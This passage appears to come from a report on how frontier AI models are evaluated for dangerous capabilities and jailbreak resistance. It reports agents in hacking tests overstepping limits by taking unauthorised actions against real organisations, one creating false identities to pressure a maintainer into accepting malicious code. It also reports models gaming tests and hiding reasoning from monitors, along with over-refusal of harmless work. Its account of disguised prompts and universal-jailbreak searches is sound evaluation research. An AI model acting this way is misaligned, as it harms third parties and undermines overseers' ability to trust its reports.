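| Refusals | Helpful-only snapshot for expert exercises and several biology tests; no safeguards in hacking tests | Counts refusals as successes for GPT-6 Astra; used a helpful-only o3 as a comparison for gpt-oss | – |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks | None described for Mythos 5.1 | Yes, for gpt-oss | No public commitment, according to Adler |
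| Attempts | Five per flaw on ExploitBench; eight on biological design | One on AI research tasks in 2025 | One on AI research tasks, later several |
| Token or time limits | 1–2 million tokens and 2–24 hours on RNA design; 300 turns on ExploitBench | Elicitation not fully described for o3 | Elicitation not fully described for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Admits scores may be too low | Yes, for covert capabilities | Yes, in the o3 report | – |

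Reed and colleagues quote the o3 report's statement that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". This warning is correct but does not help much, because it does not indicate how much higher the score could be. A score of 30% that could really be 35% calls for a different decision from one that could really be 90%. A developer could make the warning useful by reporting how much the score rose the last time it increased elicitation effort.

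### Less time, limited access and higher costs

Many outside testers work under tighter limits than developers do, so they may not catch what developers miss. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting much less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. These restrictions reduce the number of tokens and attempts they can use, and increasing these are two of the easiest ways to raise a score on hacking tasks. A tester with only a few days also has little chance to build and debug a good scaffold.

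METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and ran a small number of tests. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how well Anthropic elicited the model, so it is only partly an independent check. In its published assessment, quoted by Anthropic, METR also suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model on tasks like one of the tests, in which case that score would overstate the model's ability to do other research.

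Tests are becoming more expensive as models improve and need longer tasks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one flaw can cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before testing any models.

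Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, attributed many of these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side", he told Axios, and are in a weak position to demand more time. Better access can make a difference, as it did for SecureBio with GPT-6.2 Astra.

More time would not solve every problem. Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Testers then have to work out whether a low score reflects the model's ability or its response to being tested, and whether a high score came from cheating.

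### The danger of a realistic test

A realistic hacking test uses a model without filters and often gives it internet access, because a human attacker would have it. AISI did both in July 2026, when it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

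In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment.

The incident also makes the scores less trustworthy. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, so a failure in those runs would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability. The formula for pass@k also assumes that runs are independent, but one agent left accounts and other material on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. A later success might therefore have depended on an earlier agent's work.

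AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, then announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its control of internet access, begun to monitor agents as they worked, and reviewed the design of its tests. Restricting internet access could lower scores, because it leaves an agent with fewer tools than an attacker would have. Other changes, such as new checks that each task can be solved within the rules, could raise them.

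Other testers had similar trouble that summer. After OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking evaluations and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). OpenAI described two further incidents at outside testing partners, and noted that some of these evaluations are run with lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do. A developer or institute that wants to elicit hacking ability fully now has to pay for secure test environments as well as tokens and staff, and one that cannot afford them may have to settle for a weaker test.

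AISI's own tests have still not kept up with the models. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

### How developers defend their evaluations

Anthropic calls its automated tests for biological weapons risk necessary but not sufficient, and combines them with exercises in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. In one exercise, it paired five biologists with specialists in using language models, which addresses the worry that a scientist may not know how to prompt a model well. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Those that included plant disease specialists did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other teams.

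Anthropic's most direct answer to the charge of under-elicitation is that some weaknesses remained after it tried harder. Better scaffolds and prompts partly corrected the model's poor judgement, but Anthropic reports that the model still lacked original ideas and some necessary knowledge "even with persistent effort". This is better evidence than a single low score, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had said how much effort it made and had also tried fine-tuning, especially since it describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for experts.

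Developers also have reasons not to use every method on every model. Anthropic may skip expensive studies with human participants when a model is no more capable than earlier ones, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Publishing every detail of a successful method could help attackers or competitors, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge. And a developer can avoid the problem by assuming a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did for CB-1. In August 2026, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI similarly said it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability.

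These defences are weakest where the company still relies on a rule-out claim. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) quotes the model's system card on another 16-hour exercise. Most participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model.

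Teams with better tools might therefore have produced more feasible plans. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but wants the company to say what result would have changed its mind. He expects that someone will eventually work around the weaknesses that limit these models, and he doubts that such exercises would reveal how in advance.

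## Do refusal tests use prompts that favour the model?

Before anyone searches for a jailbreak, the people running a refusal test decide how to word the requests, how many turns each conversation lasts, which system prompt to use and how to judge the answers. Many public tests favour the model because they state harmful requests plainly and in a single turn. Anthropic and OpenAI also use harder prompts and switch off their production filters for much of this testing, which works against the model.

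### Plain and disguised requests

Wording has the largest measured effect. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, tested ten commercial models on 200 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They sent each request once as written and once in each of two disguises, and two raters classified every answer as safe or unsafe. The median attack success rate across the ten models was 33.8% without a disguise, 51.5% with one disguise and 86.0% with the other.

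The gap varied widely between models. With the stronger disguise, GPT-4.1's rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 84% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 17% to 86%. Llama 4 Maverick therefore looked clearly safer than GPT-4.1 on undisguised requests, but not on the strongly disguised ones. An easy test would miss the risk in models like these, which refuse most plain requests but answer most disguised ones. Claude Opus 4's rate stayed between 2% and 28% throughout. Mistral Small gave unsafe answers to at least 89% of the weapons requests in every form, so even an easy test would show that it was unsafe.

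Newer models have replaced all ten. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security. Their undisguised requests may not have been entirely plain, because the team used a program designed to generate adversarial prompts. If some of those requests were already worded to avoid a refusal, the true gap between plain and disguised requests was larger than the team measured.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measures risk using only adversarial prompts. Experienced red-teamers wrote 500 of them, on weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless request on the same subject. For each adversarial prompt, they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained specific harmful content. A model's risk score is the average percentage of these questions that a panel of three language models answered "yes". The table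 shows four of the 26 models.

| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

A risk score differs from an attack success rate because a model could score 40 either by answering 40% of the prompts in full or by giving partial help with all of them. FORTRESS also has no plain versions of its harmful prompts, so it can't measure how much the adversarial wording raised the scores. Some indirect evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues, who applied their two disguises to 180 of the FORTRESS prompts. The median success rate was 60.3% for the prompts as written and 63.5% with the weaker disguise, a difference that could be due to chance. The red-teamers' wording probably already had most of the effect that this disguise could have.

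More recent models show a similar gap. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) took harmful requests from an existing benchmark and used a language model to rewrite them in unfamiliar styles while keeping the same goal. Across 31 models, single-turn attacks succeeded 3.84% of the time with the original requests and about 55% of the time with the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to about 17% of the rewritten requests and OpenAI's to about 42%. The gap between original and rewritten requests was 14 percentage points for Anthropic and 72.5 for the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

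The 55% figure covers many topics besides weapons, such as defamation and bad advice about elections, but the rate for weapons requests was similar at about 57%. The DeepSeek model that rewrote the requests was also one of the three judges, which may have affected the scoring. Even so, both studies found that disguising a request greatly reduces refusals. The evidence for a reduction is strong, but the size of the reduction depends on the model and the disguise.

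### One turn or several

Longer conversations also tend to lower scores. The table gives results from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and one figure from OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. Where two percentages appear, the first was measured without a system prompt and the second with the one Anthropic uses on its consumer website.

| Test | Prompts | Turns | Production filters | Safe answers or conversations |
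|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 16 policy areas | Direct | One | Off | 94.67% / 99.53% |
| Claude, child safety | Direct | One | Off | 99.90% / 99.98% |
| Claude, child safety | Simulated user | Several | Off | 84% / 100% |
| Claude, suicide and self-harm | Direct | One | Off | 99.30% / 100% |
| Claude, suicide and self-harm | Simulated user | Several | Off | 60% / 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | 91.5% |

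Without a system prompt, the score on suicide and self-harm falls from 99.30% for single requests to 60% for conversations. The second figure's 14-point margin of error is far too small to explain the difference. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. They also noticed that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, which a single-turn test cannot reveal.

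Some of the drop comes from how Anthropic counts failures. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so every extra turn is another chance to fail. A model with a 95% chance of replying safely at each of ten independent turns would pass only about 60% of conversations (0.95^10).

OpenAI also runs long simulated conversations about self-harm, but it reports the share of individual messages that comply with its policies. By that measure, the model in this example would score 95%. Readers therefore cannot compare the two companies' figures for long conversations, even when both companies describe the result as a percentage of safe behaviour.

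The single-turn and multi-turn tests also use different requests and grading criteria, so the evidence that extra turns lower scores is weaker than the evidence on wording. Multi-turn tests are still useful because they can cover cases that single-turn tests would leave out. For example, OpenAI designs some of its tests on self-harm and violence so that typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

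### What a system prompt changes

Anthropic's consumer system prompt reduced Claude Fable 5.1's failures on direct harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. Without a system prompt, the model had the lowest score of the five Claude models in Anthropic's comparison, but with the prompt, on the consumer website, it scored within 0.01 percentage points of the best. Companies that build their own products on the model can write a different system prompt, so the 0.47% failure rate does not apply to them.

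A system prompt can raise the refusal rate in two ways. It can make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can make the model readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a signal is present. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

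d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero and higher shares above it. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the two kinds of request apart. A lower c means it is readier to refuse.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its d′ is about 2.56 and its c is 0. A stricter system prompt then makes it refuse 96% of harmful requests and 21% of harmless ones. Its score on a refusal test would improve by six points, but its d′ would still be about 2.56, because the model has become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm.

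Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The kind of prompt affected models' readiness to refuse (c) much more than their ability to distinguish requests (d′). It accounted for about 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for d′. All 13 models were more ready to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. Clearer instructions also made models more ready to refuse, but did not reliably improve their ability to distinguish requests.

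The evidence is much better for the ten open-weight models, which responded to 850 requests under each system prompt, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which responded to only 28 to 30. The analysis also counted every answer that was not a refusal as a failure to refuse, even if the model offered a safe alternative, so it measures refusal rather than how much harmful help the models give.

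Anthropic's results could reflect greater caution, better judgement or both. With the consumer website's system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests, up from 0% without it. That increase is small compared with the large reduction in harmful answers. But the 0% suggests that these harmless requests may have been too easy to show the full increase in mistaken refusals.

Comparing different models is harder than comparing system prompts on one model. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused about 41% of harmless requests in one benchmark but still gave harmful answers to about 12% of the toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B was below 1% on both measures. A model that often refuses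 harmless requests is therefore not necessarily good at refusing harmful ones. Knight and colleagues did find a trade-off among their 26 models, most of them larger and commercial, so the relationship may depend on which models researchers compare.

### Testing without the filters

To check their models' own behaviour, Anthropic and OpenAI ran the refusal tests in their September system cards without the filters that are on for most users. The scores are therefore probably lower than they would be for the complete products.

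Switching the filters on can raise the refusal rate a lot, but some of the extra refusals will be mistakes. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long professional tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. The model's safeguards had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Anthropic later adjusted the cybersecurity filters so that Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Claude Fable 5 did at launch.

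### Answer format and the judge

Most of the evidence on answer format concerns problems less serious than help with weapons. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks, with the models run directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Only one of the four includes requests that a model should refuse, in a quarter of its 500 prompts. The study therefore tests proxies for safety and provides little evidence about refusals of dangerous requests.

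In a separate experiment with 4,400 answers, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models scored 4.8 percentage points higher on the bias benchmark when the questions were open-ended, and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, they scored 9.2 points lower. The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 with multiple-choice questions to Claude Opus 4.6 with open-ended ones.

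Some of these gaps of roughly 5 to 20 points may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones. The gaps therefore do not show that the models behaved more safely in one format. Most refusal tests already use open answers, and the results do not show whether changing the format would raise or lower a refusal rate.

A scaffold can also change the format without the tester noticing. One of Gringras's scaffolds split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, and usually dropped the answer options. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, while the other two scaffolds changed it by less than one. On sycophancy, it had opposite effects on two models, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scoring 18.8 points higher. A company that puts a model inside such a scaffold cannot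 assume that the original scores still apply.

The choice of judge can affect the conclusions as much as the score. When Gringras rescored answers by looking for typical refusal phrases, this keyword method created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Nguyen and colleagues found that keyword scoring raises false alarms. It can also miss harmful answers because, as Knight and colleagues point out, a model may refuse at first and then fulfil the request in its second paragraph.

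Language models are better judges, but they disagree most about harmful answers, which matter most. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families. The judges largely agreed on how often a model refused harmless requests, but differed substantially on how often it gave harmful answers. Judges can do better with more specific questions. On the FORTRESS questions, about 8% of the panel's "yes" verdicts were wrong by human standards, and the panel missed about 6% of the answers that humans would have marked "yes". These errors nearly cancel out, so they should barely change an overall risk score, although individual verdicts are less reliable.

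### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a refusal test may refuse more than it would in ordinary use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of evaluations has already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour. In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to a report in The Decoder cited by the news site AIAIAI.FYI in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The AIAIAI.FYI article adds that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect.

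OpenAI's measurements show that the effect can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar real situations. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six were less likely to behave safely in the tests than in real use.

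Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate. Describing the test's purpose changed the rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved it in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. These models may have done badly because they misunderstood what the testers wanted.

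Hsu and Arnesen's explanation suggests that plain refusal tests are especially vulnerable, although they did not study refusals of harmful requests. An agent that meets an obstacle may have to guess what the testers are looking for, whereas a blunt request for a weapon makes the purpose obvious. A model that recognised such a test would probably guess its purpose correctly and refuse, which would inflate the refusal rate by an unknown amount.

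Developers also have trouble detecting when a model recognises a test. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI looked for reasoning about grading or monitoring in the model's written chain of thought. But OpenAI also found that Astra can control what it writes there better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the test is therefore only weak evidence that Astra has not noticed it.

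### The case for plain prompts

Plain prompts test how a model responds when someone asks for something harmful without knowing any jailbreaks. They are also easy to run, because each test takes one message and needs no skilled attacker, so it is practical to cover many subjects and languages, as Anthropic does, and to repeat the test for every model.

Repeating the same requests across models can reveal small changes. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the difference to requests about illegal drugs. The comparison works only if the company runs both models on the same version of the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both revise their tests, so scores from system cards published at different times may not be comparable.

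Fixed sets of jailbreaks are less suitable for measuring progress. OpenAI acknowledges that older models do badly on its fixed jailbreak tests partly because it designed the prompts to defeat them. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on the hacking jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59%. If OpenAI chose the hacking prompts in the same way, this comparison exaggerates Astra's progress. To reduce the separate problem of training a model for the test, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed sets from an attacker that it had not used in training.

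Plain tests cannot separate good models once scores are close to the maximum. OpenAI's earlier tests had reached that point, so it introduced harder prompts based on real conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary use. A reader who took them as the chance of a harmful answer in everyday conversation would greatly overestimate that chance.

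A plain test misleads when a developer cites it as evidence that safeguards will stop someone who is trying to get around them. Llama 4 Maverick refused or safely answered 83% of the undisguised weapons requests but only 14% of those in the stronger disguise, so the 83% figure would have been almost useless for that purpose. A plain test can also mislead when used to rank models, as the comparison with GPT-4.1 shows.

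Anthropic's 99.53% score is different because the company states the test conditions and publishes adversarial tests in the same system card. The score is reasonable evidence of how Claude responds to people who make direct requests on the consumer website. It does not measure the chance that Claude will resist a jailbreak. But publishing the conditions does not help if the model recognised the test, because even a careful reader could not detect that from the score.

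## How do refusal results change when testers search harder?

In July 2026, four leading models differed much more in their resistance to jailbreaks than in their responses to plain harmful requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit research group FAR.AI sent each model 360 harmful requests about weapons and hacking, ten times each. Claude Fable 5 answered none of them harmfully, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. The researchers then ran the same search for jailbreaks on all four models. They found hundreds that worked against Gemini and Grok but none that worked against Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol had looked equally safe on plain requests.

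### Ways to search and a way to count

The simplest search is repeated sampling, in which a program sends the same request, or small variations on it, many times. This can work because a model's answers vary between tries. In automated rewriting, a second language model writes the prompts, often using the target's last answer to improve the next prompt. Expert teams choose their approach from experience. Public contests pay large numbers of people for successful attacks, which brings in more ideas than a single team would have.

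Testers also combine these methods. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that experts at AISI used a program to send thousands of prompts to a model that had refused to help make a lethal mixture. The model eventually gave them a recipe.

To compare searches, testers need to fix a budget. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, define the attack success rate at a budget of B attempts as

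ASR@B = (1/n) × Σ s_i(B)

where n is the number of harmful requests, and s_i(B) is 1 if at least one of the first B attempts at request i gets a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a test has four requests. The first succeeds on attempt 1, the second on attempt 8, the third on attempt 60, and the fourth never does. The attack success rate is then 25% at a budget of one, 50% at ten and 75% at a hundred.

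An attempt here means one call to the target model. Every search has to make these calls, outsiders can count them, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker. But two searches with the same B can still use different amounts of computing, because automated rewriting also requires computing on the attacker's side.

ASR@B allows a different prompt for each request. A universal jailbreak can be reused and works on most requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Anyone trying to build a weapon would have many questions, and with a universal jailbreak they would need to search only once. A model could have a high ASR@100 and no universal jailbreak if a different prompt worked for each request.

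### What FAR.AI's search found

FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks. Its toolkit combines 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, into complete attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

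| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found with expert guidance (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the random search was a good guide to where each model was weak. However, it greatly understated how often attacks could succeed with expert guidance.

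FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the technical report gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The report's random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models.

Filters probably explain most of the biology result. Even with no jailbreak, the four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model could answer. Errors by the automated judges may also have contributed. Timm and colleagues checked the judges against human labels and found that they had missed a third of the successful jailbreak attempts in biology. If they missed that many throughout, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. But the judges passed ten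 expert-guided biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so judging errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, even with expert guidance, but at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

### How FAR.AI estimates the cost

The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,650. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time in random order. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. The survivors then face a longer test of about 100 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is roughly

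price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

with an upward correction if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another. Ten variations on one idea are harder to come across by chance than ten separate ideas.

A universal jailbreak for Grok costs an estimated $102 to $206 in every domain except biology, and one for Gemini $307 to $581. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay several times more, up to an estimated $6,200 for a hacking jailbreak against Gemini.

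Which domain looks weakest depends on the method. Hacking is Grok's cheapest domain by simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second method, so the individual dollar figures are rough. The order of the models is more reliable because it stayed the same when the team varied the assumptions.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it estimated an upper limit on how common they are. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 95% of the time. The true share is therefore probably lower, and an attacker should expect to try more than 330 combinations before finding one that works, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200.

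That figure is the same for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. It reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the safeguards, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also does not measure the cost of a different kind of search.

The imagined attacker picks combinations at random and learns nothing from the model's answers. FAR.AI chose this attacker to set a minimum bar, which it calls the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, and left out searches that adapt to the target because they are often more complex and expensive. A more skilled attacker could probably find a jailbreak for less money. But the cost estimate is too low in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and pays only for the queries. The team also checked whether answers were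 specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate, so some jailbreaks may have produced instructions that would not work.

### What a public contest measures

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run public jailbreaking contests since 2024 and relaunched them in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of the contest held from 16 to 27 November. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models without knowing which model was which. They broke a model's safeguards in 157,308 attempts (2.8%), and 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

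You can't work out the percentage of participants who succeed from the percentage of attempts that succeed, or vice versa. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 messages each. If ten of them succeed with every message and the rest never do, 1% of attempts and 1% of participants succeed. If everyone succeeds exactly once, the rate per attempt is still 1%, but 100% of participants succeed.

In the real contest, about a quarter of the participants achieved all the breaks, averaging 133 each. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent just 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some participants were probably much more skilled than the rest, and some probably found an approach that worked and reused it. Many of the unsuccessful participants may also have sent only a few messages before giving up.

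The share of participants who succeeded is a better estimate of the chance that one determined person gets through, although 26% is too high for any single well-defended model because breaking any model in the contest counted. The rate per attempt is more useful to a provider estimating how many harmful answers a stream of attacks would produce. That rate may make a model look safer than it is, since each message counts as an attempt and one success may take several messages. If one of the 1,179 successful participants publishes a working jailbreak, the other 3,329 participants no longer need to find their own.

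The share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan ran an earlier contest with AISI in March and April 2025, in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced 62,000 breaks, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The fall from 3.4% to 2.8% isn't good evidence that safeguards have improved, because the set of models had changed and the earlier contest covered only harmful actions by AI agents. Prizes in the 2025 contest totalled $171,800, less than $3 per break, though the participants' time was worth more than the prizes.

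Gray Swan also uses attacks from its contests to test new models, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates cannot show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

### When the budget changes the ranking

Researchers who publish a new attack usually choose their own budget and judge. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five published attacks that use several turns of conversation, testing them on the same 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The large budget gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, while the small one allowed ten exchanges and no restarts. The team also rescored the answers, counting a success only if three different judges all agreed.

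The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, against GPT-5, the most resistant of the four models tested. The letters stand for the five attacks.

| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| B | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| C | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| D | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
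| E | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

With the original judges, attack A ranks first on the large budget and attack B on the small one. With three judges, attack D drops from second place to fourth when the budget shrinks, while attack E rises from fourth to second because its result barely changes. A developer that tested GPT-5 only with attack E would have seen almost no benefit from a larger budget and might have concluded that more searching was pointless.

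For some attacks, the judging mattered even more than the budget. B's rate on the large budget falls from 71.1% to 12.0% when all three judges must agree. That requirement may be too strict, because a mistake by one judge makes a real success count as a failure, so the true rate is probably between the two.

The budget had less effect on the order of the models. GPT-5 was the hardest to break with all five attacks on both budgets, but its lead varied. With attack A and the original judge, GPT-5 did 17 percentage points better than the small model Llama 3 8B on the small budget, and less than 3 points better on the large one. Testing only with the small budget would have greatly exaggerated the difference in safety between them.

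Changing the budget can also reverse a comparison when the same judge scores every attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that one attack led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls per request but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100 calls.

### How long experts need

Success rates are less useful for the best-defended models, where most attempts fail. For these models, UK AISI measures how many hours a skilled team takes to find an attack that works. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort and says that AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

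The two times behind the 40-fold figure may not be directly comparable. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes measure how long it took to apply a known method, while the seven hours may include the search for a new one. Neither time includes the years the team had spent building tools and experience. A novice working alone might never succeed, but might need only minutes with a ready-made jailbreak found online.

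For one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the latest models took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. In an AISI contest with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, so developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models get smarter.

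More recent figures are for hacking. By May 2026, the red team had got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, The Star reported. The AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that AISI then found universal hacking jailbreaks "within hours" when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI says it fixed them before the public launch.

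The similar times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 do not mean that safeguards stopped improving, because the cases involve different systems and perhaps different kinds of harm, and the attackers had improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's search deliberately left out methods that adapt to the target. This helps explain why GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 1,500 prepared attacks in July, although AISI had broken an earlier version within hours.

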